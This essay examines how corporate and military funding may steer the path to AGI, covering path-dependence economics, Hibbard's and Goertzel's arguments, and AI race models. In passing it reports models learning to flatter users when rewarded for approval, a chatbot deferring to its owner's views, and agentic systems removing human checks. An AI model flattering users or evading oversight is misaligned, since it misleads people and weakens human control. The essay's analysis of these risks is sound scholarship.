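# How commercial and military funding shapes the path to artificial general intelligence

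## Who pays for AI research, and what path dependence means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Companies pay for most of the advanced research that may lead to it. Armed forces paid for much of the field before companies did, and they still buy from it. Funders decide which projects get staff and computers. Critics worry that commercial and military money pushes researchers toward particular kinds of system, possibly in ways that will be hard to undo.

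The worry that funding shapes AI research raises two questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether funders change which kinds of AI researchers build. A field that depends on chatbot subscriptions may put its effort into large language models, which learn by predicting text, and leave robots or rule-based reasoning to a few university groups. The second is whether funders change the goals that finished systems pursue. Two companies can train the same design toward different goals, one to keep people talking and the other to finish users' work quickly. Retraining a model for a new customer may take months, but moving to another design could also mean replacing the chips, the software and much of the staff's training. Both questions concern the research environment, meaning the funders, customers, hardware, career rewards and rules under which researchers work.

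### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, sometimes far better than any person. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that Google's search engine has been better than any individual human at recalling facts for at least a decade, yet nobody has called it AGI. Excel outperforms people at financial equations and is no closer to being AGI. Breadth is therefore a better test for AGI than strength at a task, but researchers disagree about how to define breadth.

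In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version scores an agent over every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. François Chollet objected in 2019 that a developer can get a high score with enough data or by tailoring the system to the test. He instead measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of the skills it already has. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) combines the two ideas, defining general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given sufficient time and information. This definition excludes specialists such as chess engines and leaves open what the system is made of. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues prefer a scale to a threshold, and grade systems separately on how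 well they perform and on the range of tasks they can do.

Companies have their own definitions, some of them economic, such as OpenAI's test of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The choice of definition matters for funding because it determines what counts as progress. A laboratory that follows Chollet would spend its money on learning from few examples, while one that follows an economic definition could reasonably spend it on automating office jobs one after another. Today's leading models can do too many kinds of work to be called "narrow", but whether they count as AGI depends on the definition.

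The term "artificial general intelligence" has a military background. Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution* credits it to Mark Gubrud, a University of Maryland graduate student who in 1997 wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns machines that could build weapons, and copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. It presents advanced AI as a second route to the same danger. Gubrud defined such AI as systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human mind.

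Gubrud reasoned that people had set the pace of the Cold War arms race. They got tired, made mistakes and sometimes resisted being herded into senseless wars. If machines replaced them, a state could order its arms industry and its forces into action without delay or resistance, and its rivals would hurry to keep up. This argument is about what states would do with AGI, and it does not show that military funding would alter the design. Gubrud did expect the American military to sponsor much of the research, but he was writing about nanotechnology.

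### The money in 2026

The heavy spenders on AI are companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five of them plan capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. The United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year, but that also has to cover ships, fuel and salaries. Even after a generous deduction for company spending unrelated to AI, the five firms almost certainly spend far more on AI than the American armed forces do.

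Capital spending is a rough guide to research, since the same data centres train new models and serve the customers of old ones, but it does show how far ahead companies have committed themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports a Bloomberg count of future commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, with $1.3 trillion in leases that have yet to begin and $1.9 trillion in other orders. The count is rough because the companies report their figures differently and some of the money will go to things other than data centres. Some of the leases run for 30 years, far longer than any AI model has stayed in use. A building with a large power supply can house different chips later, so a long lease commits a company more to large-scale computing than to one AI design.

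Customers supply a growing share of the money. In July 2026, Axios (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $120 billion, with some 60% going to Anthropic because it leads among corporate customers. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* gives a similar figure of almost $10 billion a month for the use of GPT and Claude models. Yet the five big builders plan to spend nearly seven times that annual revenue. They have other businesses to draw on, but in the third quarter all of them except Microsoft spent more on capital than their operations brought in, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. They have to cover the shortfall from savings, lenders or shareholders, so the money comes from people betting on what customers will want several years from now.

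These sums show who pays for AI research today, but not who set the field's direction, because a small amount of money early on can have more influence than a much larger amount later. Economists study this possibility as path dependence.

### How a worse option can win

An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of earlier choices as well as on the merits of the options. The usual cause is increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both sides, but once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, everybody else joins it. After that, no individual driver can be bribed to change sides.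 Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences.

Neither side of the road is better than the other. A numerical example from Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, shows how increasing returns can also favour the worse of two technologies. The payoff to a new adopter depends on how many people have already taken the same option:

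| Earlier adoptions of the same option | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from option A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Payoff from option B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. After ten adoptions, A's return has risen to 11, while B's is still 4 because nobody has tried it, so the next person also chooses A. The forty-first adopter compares 14 with 4. If the first forty people had all chosen B, that adopter would have received 16. The two options offer the same return at 30 adoptions each, and B is better beyond that, but nobody adopts B because each person sensibly chooses the option that offers more at the time.

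In this example A is bound to win. The 1983 paper adds chance by supposing two kinds of adopter, R and S, who turn up in random order. Write *n*A and *n*B for the numbers who have already chosen each technology. An R-type gets *a*R + *r·n*A from A and *b*R + *r·n*B from B. An S-type gets *a*S + *s·n*A from A and *b*S + *s·n*B from B. R-types start out preferring A (*a*R is larger than *b*R) and S-types start out preferring B. With increasing returns, *r* and *s* are positive, and an S-type will abandon B once

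*n*A − *n*B > (*b*S − *a*S) / *s*.

From then on both types choose A, and its lead can only grow. If S-types prefer B by 5 points and each adoption adds 1 point, for example, A wins permanently once it leads by six. Likewise, R-types switch to B once B's lead passes a limit. Until one technology reaches its limit, the lead moves up and down like the running score of a series of coin tosses, so a few early arrivals can decide the outcome. Someone who knew every preference and payoff, but not the order of arrival, could not predict the winner.

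Arthur deliberately kept the model simple. In it, adopters cannot wait, they ignore future adopters, and nobody owns either technology or can set its price. Critics of the theory challenged these assumptions.

### When lock-in is a mistake

The best-known real-world example is the typewriter keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that the standard QWERTY layout is much worse than August Dvorak's later one, and survives because of a coordination failure. Typists do not learn Dvorak's layout because machines that use it are hard to find, and those machines stay rare because no typists have learned it. David repeated a claim that a typist who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting, and concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system.

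The economists Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the history of this case in an earlier paper, and in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* they call the case highly problematic. The ten-day figure is also a problem for David's own argument. If retraining paid for itself that quickly, any employer with many typists could have profited by retraining them, without waiting for anyone else to switch.

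Their wider complaint is that writers on path dependence prove a weak claim and then help themselves to a strong one. They distinguish three degrees:

- **First degree.** An early choice has lasting effects and would cost something to reverse, but it does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left one morning may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
- **Second degree.** The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. People regret it, and they had no better way of choosing.
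- **Third degree.** A better alternative was known, or someone could have found it out, and a workable way of reaching it existed at a cost below the gain. People went down the worse path all the same, or stay on it now.

Only the third degree, remediable lock-in, is a failure in the economic sense, and it requires a workable alternative. If organising a switch would cost more than the switch is worth, Liebowitz and Margolis do not count staying put as an error, however good the alternative looks on paper.

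They also think remediable lock-in is rare, because somebody can make money by fixing it. Suppose the options in the table are two towns, where firms earn more as other firms move in. Whoever owns the land in town B can offer the first arrivals low rent and recover the loss from later ones. On the table's figures, the owner would have to add 6 for each of the first ten arrivals and 3 for each of the next ten, 90 in all, before B could match a still-empty A without a subsidy. If a hundred firms are coming and payoffs keep rising at the same rate, the firms will earn a total of 1,750 in B against 1,450 in A, and the extra 300 is more than enough to cover the 90. Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, apparently because they counted one row too many, but their conclusion still holds. For a technology, a patent can serve the same purpose as owning the land.

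B was the better choice for all hundred firms at the start. But once forty have settled in A, the remaining sixty would earn 990 by joining them and only 690 by starting afresh in B. Paying for the move to B would have been worthwhile at the start, but it no longer is. So whether a push *could have been avoided* is a separate question from whether it *can still be undone*, and the two questions need different evidence.

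Liebowitz and Margolis use the home video recorder as a historical test, because many people believe that its worse format, VHS, beat the better one, Betamax. Sony brought out Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS used a larger cassette, which held more tape and so recorded for longer at a given picture quality. This mattered to buyers, who wanted to record whole films and football games. RCA began selling a $1,000 VHS machine in the summer of 1977, promising four hours of recording. Zenith cut the price of its Betamax machine to $996, but within months VHS was outselling Betamax. The episode shows that a head start can fail, though it is weaker evidence about industries in which most buyers have already spent large sums on the leading option.

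### Where AI gets its increasing returns

When the model is applied to AI, technologies A and B become research approaches, and the adopters become laboratories, researchers and investors. The leading approach is currently the transformer, a neural network design published in 2017 and used in nearly all leading language models. It plausibly becomes more rewarding as more people use it, for several reasons.

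Chip makers tune their products to the programs that most customers run, so an unfamiliar design may run slowly for reasons unrelated to its merit. The researcher Sara Hooker named this effect the hardware lottery. Shared software improves as more engineers use and fix it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* describes a similar pattern in railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. Students learn the methods that employers hire for, and employers then build on those methods because graduates know them. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, can have a similar effect, because an approach whose strengths lie outside the usual tests will look poor. Investors who have lent money for a data centre, expecting ever-larger language models to fill it, have little reason to welcome a design that needs a tenth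 of the machines.

Aims may also become locked in, though more because of customers than chips. A company whose subscribers pay for an obliging assistant risks losing them if it trains the next version to do something else.

Fletcher and Khan describe the dominant models as products of particular choices about interfaces, training and business models, and warn against treating the present state of AI as inevitable. Even if they are right, this shows only that history mattered, which is first-degree path dependence, and not that the field made a mistake. A critic who says it did has to identify a better path, show that somebody knew or could have known about it, and show that the benefits of taking it would have outweighed the drawbacks.

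AI also differs from Arthur's model in ways that support Liebowitz and Margolis's argument. The adopters are few, rich and well informed. They plan years ahead, own much of what they build, and could each afford to back a promising rival design for a long time. Where the better design is just the one users would pay more for, the landowner's remedy should work fairly well.

Private backing works badly in two situations. The first arises because a backer can recover only what customers will pay, while a safer design may mainly benefit people who are not customers. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that the literature attributes bad paths partly to missing markets and to the fact that some of the people affected are not yet born. The second arises when nobody knows how good the competing technologies are, as in a 1991 model by Robin Cowan that they discuss. In that model, each trial both improves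 a technology and teaches people about its merits. A laboratory that tries an odd approach pays for the experiment, but its rivals can learn from the result for free, so there may be too few experiments. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this remediable in principle, since a planner who counted everyone's benefit could pay for the missing trials. For AI research, that planner would presumably be a government or a charity, and it would also have to choose experiments without knowing which approaches are best.

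There are four main views on where the present funding leads. Some people expect general AI to take on the purposes of the companies and armed forces that paid for it. Others think competition favours fast, autonomous and poorly restrained systems, whoever funds them. A third group, mostly AI researchers, thinks industry settled on the transformer too early and left other approaches short of money and talent. Optimists think the market will produce general and controllable AI anyway, because customers will pay most for a system that can do many jobs and does what they ask.

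## The view that general AI will inherit its funders' purposes

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, said in 2018 that most AI was for "spying, brainwashing, or killing". Intelligence agencies fund the spying, armed forces fund the killing, and by "brainwashing" he presumably meant advertising. He expects general AI to grow out of systems that companies and governments already run, and so to start with those systems' aims. An AGI that grew out of surveillance software, targeted advertising and weapons would begin by treating people as things to watch, persuade or attack. Goertzel also doubts that transformers can lead to AGI, but his worry about aims would apply to any design.

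The argument has two premises: that most AI serves such purposes, and that a general system would keep its predecessors' purposes. The first premise was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now. Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, still account for about two fifths of what the five biggest builders plan to spend in 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic now earn much of their revenue from companies that want help with software and office work, and advertising revenue can pay for products unrelated to advertising. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise.

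### Hibbard's version

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had already made a similar argument that does not depend on ancestry. He thinks of a mind as a reinforcement learner, which learns whichever behaviour brings it more reward. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) divides such a mind into four parts: the rewards, the procedure for learning from them, a model of the world for tracing causes and effects, and a discount rate that sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones. The rewards supply the motives, so two machines with the same learning procedure and the same model of the world could still pursue different things if their builders rewarded different things.

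*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) argues that the organisations building general AI, rather than their researchers, will choose its rewards. Corporations will build machines that value profit, and governments will build machines that value political and military power. The paper was a response to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that studied how to make AI friendly to people. The institute expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get the machine's goals right. Hibbard replied that even if a researcher with better intentions made the breakthrough, rich organisations would get hold of it, because the researcher would publish it, sell it or already work for them. The most powerful systems would run on $5 billion computers, which nobody with a $5,000 desktop machine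 could match.

Governments could also seize the work. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, gives the example of George Davida, a Milwaukee professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The American government threatened him with prison if he continued or publicised his research. But Hibbard adds that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress cryptography research, so the example also shows how hard it is to keep a useful idea secret.

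Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, names the biggest investors in AI as financial traders who wanted an advantage in the markets and armed forces that wanted to lose fewer soldiers, and calls both motives "relatively innocent". Hibbard thought the danger would come once machines became much more intelligent than people. The 2008 article explains that human organisations are subject to a check that such machines may lack. A mining company may poison the people who live near its mines while its shareholders are too far away to notice, but the shareholders would be horrified if they saw it, whereas a machine that valued only profit would not. Intelligent weapons would remove another check, since a small group could then rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers.

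Parts of this argument have held up well. Companies now spend far more than $5 billion on a single large data centre, and their AI systems hold personal conversations with huge numbers of people, which Hibbard had identified as the mark of a dangerous system. When he wrote, the Department of Defense was the largest funder of AI research. Companies have since overtaken it, but his argument covered them too. He had less evidence that organisations would give their machines such narrow values. Even if profit is its motive, a company has to keep its customers, obey the law and avoid scandals, so it has reasons to reward much besides immediate profit.

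The second part of his 2002 book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, is titled "Super-intelligent Machines Must Love all Humans". As a remedy, he proposes that a broad public movement press governments to require machines to value everyone's long-term life satisfaction.

### Goals come from training

An obvious objection to Goertzel's version is that a trained system gets its goals from its own training, whatever its predecessors did. Developers usually start a new base model from random numbers. They can also reuse a design without keeping its original purpose. Google researchers introduced the transformer for translation, and others have since trained it to write software and predict the shapes of proteins.

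Goertzel's own project, OpenCog, illustrates the same point. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) describe a system that works out smaller goals from explicit top-level ones. Its developers built some of the learning modules largely for narrow AI, yet they could choose the top-level goals separately. For characters in virtual worlds, they chose needs such as energy, certainty and company.

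Goertzel's supporters can reply that the same funders choose the new training. An advertising company still has its commercial aims when it trains an AGI from scratch. This is a good reply, but it replaces the idea of inheritance with Hibbard's argument. The difference affects whether anyone can undo the funders' influence. If purposes came down through the technology, a charity that took over a company's models would have to work against the purposes already in them. But if purposes come from whoever directs the training, the charity could retrain the models with other aims, and would mainly need the money to do it.

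Funders may not get the AI they pay for either. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard worried less that a machine would fail to learn human values than that it would know the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" and dominate everyone else for their benefit. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, answered that a machine able to learn what people value need not act on it. He compared getting the first superintelligent machine to do so to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. If he was right, that machine is as unlikely to act on its owner's values as on anyone else's. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution and attributed their disagreement to different intuitions.

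Training can also succeed only partly. A company may want customers who stay for decades, but reward its model for the ratings users give today, because it can measure those. The model may then learn to seek high ratings, a goal that comes from the company's business but isn't quite what the company wanted.

### How a purpose could carry over

Funders could pass on their purposes through the training objectives and data, the staff and their culture, the owner's instructions to the finished system, and the definition of success.

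Training is the most direct way for funders' purposes to enter an AI system, because it changes the model itself. Language models first learn to predict text from the web and other sources, most of which people wrote for reasons unconnected with AI. Companies then shape the models with examples, human ratings and scored tasks that they choose. Funders' purposes enter mostly at this later stage, and researchers have found in experiments that rewarding a model for users' approval can make it flatter them.

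A new model can inherit traits from older ones, since developers train it partly on text that they wrote. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, then trained other models on strings of numbers it had generated. Those models picked up the preference too, though generally only if they had the same starting point as the first. A habit that a company trained for one customer could conceivably reach later models without anybody intending it. However, a preference for owls is very different from a drive for profit, and a company that noticed an unwanted habit could train against it.

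The evidence on whether staff can resist their funders' purposes is mixed. Muehlhauser suggested persuading a few key researchers of the dangers, and gave the example of Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience, but the project built the bomb without him. Staff who act together, however, can overrule the people formally in charge. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees were hoping to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, so their interests were close to the investors', although loyalty to Altman and distrust of the board may also have motivated them. Google's employees opposed military funding in 2018, when their protests led the company not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing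 drone footage.

Instructions change a model's behaviour fastest and are the easiest to reverse. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI said the model's reasoning had led it to search for the company's or Musk's views, and rewrote its instructions to stop this. A model can evidently follow its owner's views without being instructed to, and the owner can change that with a few lines of text.

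Customers set the tasks for most commercial models, within limits that the company sets, so these models serve many purposes at once. Hibbard's fear applies more to an owner who stops selling access and keeps the best system for private use. In that case, a system that reliably followed instructions would be more dangerous than an unreliable one, and it would work just as reliably for anyone who took over the company.

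### Who decides what counts as AGI

The definition of success has an earlier effect, because it influences what researchers try to build. OpenAI's test of "economically valuable work" comes from its 2018 charter. A system could pass this test without being good at bringing up a child or caring for an elderly parent, since people mostly do those things unpaid.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had reason to want a more exact test of AGI, because its rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the two companies tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This threshold makes sense as a contract term, because it kept OpenAI from cutting off Microsoft by announcing AGI early. It is a poor test of intelligence, since a company can make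 that much without AGI. Alphabet made a profit of $100 billion in 2024, chiefly by selling advertisements.

The threshold once governed a great deal of money, but it lost most of its importance within about three years. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirmed one. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would run until 2030, whatever the technology had achieved by then. At least this part of the research environment, therefore, was not locked in.

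Other critics object to the goal itself. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argued in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that definitions of AGI depend on choices about what to value, and that researchers present these choices as technical matters. The three writers want a wider range of people to help make them.

A larger group led by Blili-Hamelin went further in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), describing six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is a "goal lottery", in which a goal wins because of incentives or luck, as designs do in the hardware lottery. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when researchers put off deciding what a system is for and how to test it, on the grounds that it will be general. The group would prefer researchers to pursue many specific goals. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical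 of the industry, argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI also helps companies justify their spending and resist regulation, since almost any drawback looks small beside a machine that is supposed to solve everything.

These critics are right that definitions contain values, but funders did not invent the goal. Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Goertzel and Shane Legg took it up in the 2000s, when hardly anyone would pay for such research. Companies adopted the goal later and redefined it in economic terms. The new definition may not have changed much inside the laboratories, because a company that depends on selling help with office work would try to automate that work under any definition. It probably has more influence on outsiders, such as a government deciding what to subsidise or a student choosing a subject.

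### Changing the environment before AGI arrives

If funders' purposes do carry over to general AI, someone would have to change the research environment before it is built. Goertzel and Pitt propose nine ways to make a friendly AGI more likely, though they regard none as a guarantee. Four concern the machine and its upbringing: the capacity for several kinds of ethical understanding, moral teaching suited to its stage of development, stable goals, and slow early self-improvement with people closely involved. The other five concern the world around it.

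Goertzel and Pitt want many more people to supply the machine's values. An AGI closely connected to the internet could learn ethics from a wide variety of people at once, for example by controlling characters in online games and getting feedback on their behaviour. Developers could also gather a consensus online to set its top goals. Because arguments on the internet seldom end in consensus, Goertzel and Pitt also call for better tools for discussion between people who disagree. Their model is a method that helped opponents in South Africa explore possible futures together as apartheid ended. They want to blend views so that each side recognises enough of its own in the result, which an average would not achieve.

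They also propose a community of AGIs with similar ethics, each able to inspect the others' thinking and correct one that goes wrong. They concede that this would fail if one member suddenly became far more powerful than the rest. Their last two proposals are to develop the theory of machine ethics alongside the software, and to start soon. A profit-seeking company has no obvious reason to let the public write its machine's top goals. Goertzel later founded SingularityNET, a decentralised AI network, partly to do without such companies.

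Goertzel and Pitt prefer open development, in which anyone can read and change the code, though they call this an intuition and admit there are arguments against it. They distrust self-appointed elites deciding for everyone, and they expect outsiders to find faults that insiders miss. A closed group can also lose control of its secret to a defector or to someone stronger. Hibbard argues in *Open Source AI* that the people who design and fund AI are agents for all of humanity, whether they like it or not, and that openness reduces corruption because agents find it harder to serve themselves when everyone can see their work.

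Open code may also help terrorists and careless amateurs. Hibbard expects well-meaning builders, backed by the resources of democratic governments, to stay ahead of them. Goertzel and Pitt observe that terrorist groups have made little use of published knowledge about dangerous technologies, because their members tend to lack the skills to apply it. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2012, because a capable open model can supply much of that skill.

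Openness is also hard to keep up when investors expect a return. In an undated reading list, Goertzel recommends OpenAI's early open-source work but notes that the company had not committed to long-term openness. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, design or training data. Several other companies do publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Outsiders can then retrain those models for purposes the funder never had, although they may not know what the funder originally trained the models to do.

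Goertzel and Pitt do not expect governments to ban AGI research, either before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AI is within reach. Before it, a government that banned AGI research would have to ban useful narrow AI as well, since nobody can draw a legal line between the two. A workshop of about a dozen experts tried to devise tests for AGI and reached no definitive conclusion. After the Sputnik moment, the benefits of AGI would be too obvious for a ban to be likely. Some countries would continue their research while others negotiated, and a ban that failed could leave the work to the states least concerned with ethics.

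They also thought that AGI research would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a nuclear test. This part of the argument is weaker now because training a leading model takes a vast number of specialised chips and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. Hibbard also thought a ban was hopeless, but he wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules on it. Its job would be easier if only a few rich organisations could afford the computers.

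Goertzel and Pitt's most surprising advice is to build AGI sooner. They reasoned that because computers and programming tools keep improving, turning the same ideas into a working system would take longer in 2012 than in 2022. Starting early would therefore leave time to revise the theory of machine ethics at each stage. If work started late, people with little interest in ethics could rush ahead by brute force. Nobody can follow this advice now that the computing power has arrived. It also had a weakness that Hibbard had identified nine years earlier: well-meaning researchers cannot keep their progress to themselves. If they publish it, as Goertzel and Pitt wanted, the richest organisations can develop it fastest, for their own purposes.

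## The view that competition itself selects for risky systems

Hibbard and Goertzel worried about what rich organisations would want from their machines, but much of the literature on AI safety puts less weight on motives. A developer with decent aims may still release a dangerous system, because stopping to make it safer could mean losing to a rival, and because customers and armed forces tend to choose systems that need less supervision. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that competition between laboratories and between countries speeds up AI development and selects for more autonomous systems, which they consider more dangerous.

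If this view is right, changing the funders would achieve little. A charity that took over a leading laboratory would still face the same rivals and would have to keep up with them or drop out.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the precautions the losers took.

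Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while for a team with *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and skipping precautions gains little, but when μ is small, a reckless team can beat a much more skilful one.

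Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation in 2013, since laboratories knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s*, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the team gains ε*se*/μ.
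- If the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. This costs it ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost. That gives *se*/μ = 1/*n*, or

*s* = μ/(*ne*), capped at 1.

In the paper's formula, with μ = *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. The benefit to a team of reducing safety is the same however many rivals it has, but the reduction can cause a disaster only if that team wins, which is less likely with more rivals. Even a sixth team that joined to make the race safer would raise the risk to 83% if it felt the same enmity as the other five.

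### Why knowing more can make the race worse

The paper's most surprising finding is that risk goes up when teams learn about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks to compensate.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. This is not worthwhile if *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value to the second team of letting the leader win. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, and takes the biggest risks when the race is close.

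The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When enmity is lower, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because a team that can see it is far ahead has less reason to take risks. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

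Nobody can measure μ or *e* for real laboratories, so the percentages are useful only for comparing cases. Companies now publish test scores and try one another's products, so they are probably closer to the last column than the first.

Some evidence suggests that people behave like the teams in such models. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a related model in which the race has many rounds. Safe players pay a cost and move at normal speed, while unsafe players avoid the cost and move faster but bear the risk themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race with a similar choice. Players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often. Unsafe play persisted even when it carried a substantial personal risk, and the results fit players responding to their opponent's last move. These findings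 come from exploratory analyses, and a player in an experiment has much less to lose than a company does.

### Why buyers prefer agents to tools

Competition may also affect which kind of system developers build. An AI tool gives people information and leaves the action to them, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, while an agent takes the action itself. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists four characteristics that make a system more of an agent: it can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a person in between, it behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective, and it makes long-term plans. For example, someone who reviews a scientific literature with a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the notes, whereas a more agentic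 system can do all of this when given only the topic.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in the early 2010s that people could get most of the benefits of general AI from tools, with much less danger. Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents in the market, mainly because people are slow. If a human check takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As the software improves, the check accounts for a larger share of the delay, and the firm gains more by removing it.

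Chess shows how a person's contribution can disappear. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people who were not grandmasters won by choosing among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, by Branwen's account, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

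Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and what to look up, and it can always behave like a tool by only answering questions. This argument is less convincing than the one about speed. Language models gained most of their knowledge without acting in the world, and companies added the ability to act afterwards. Branwen also assumes that the agent will stay within its limits when it should, which is the point in dispute.

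*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives three reasons to expect AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation. First, many valuable tasks, such as running a business or a military campaign, seem to need planning. Second, training a general planner may be the cheapest way to automate even tasks that do not need one. Third, planning may appear unintentionally in a sophisticated system. The second reason applies even if buyers do not care whether a system can plan, just as people who would be happy with fireproof tables will buy flammable ones if flammable wood is the only material.

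Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, but also gives reasons for doubt. Translation and protein classification do not seem to need planning. People have a poor record of predicting which abilities a machine will need for a task, because they look at how humans do it. A company could also automate a chief executive's work with separate systems to propose plans, forecast earnings, predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and divide up the work. The combination would still plan, but people could keep a check on it by doing some of the steps themselves. Eric Drexler has similarly proposed general AI made of specialised services.

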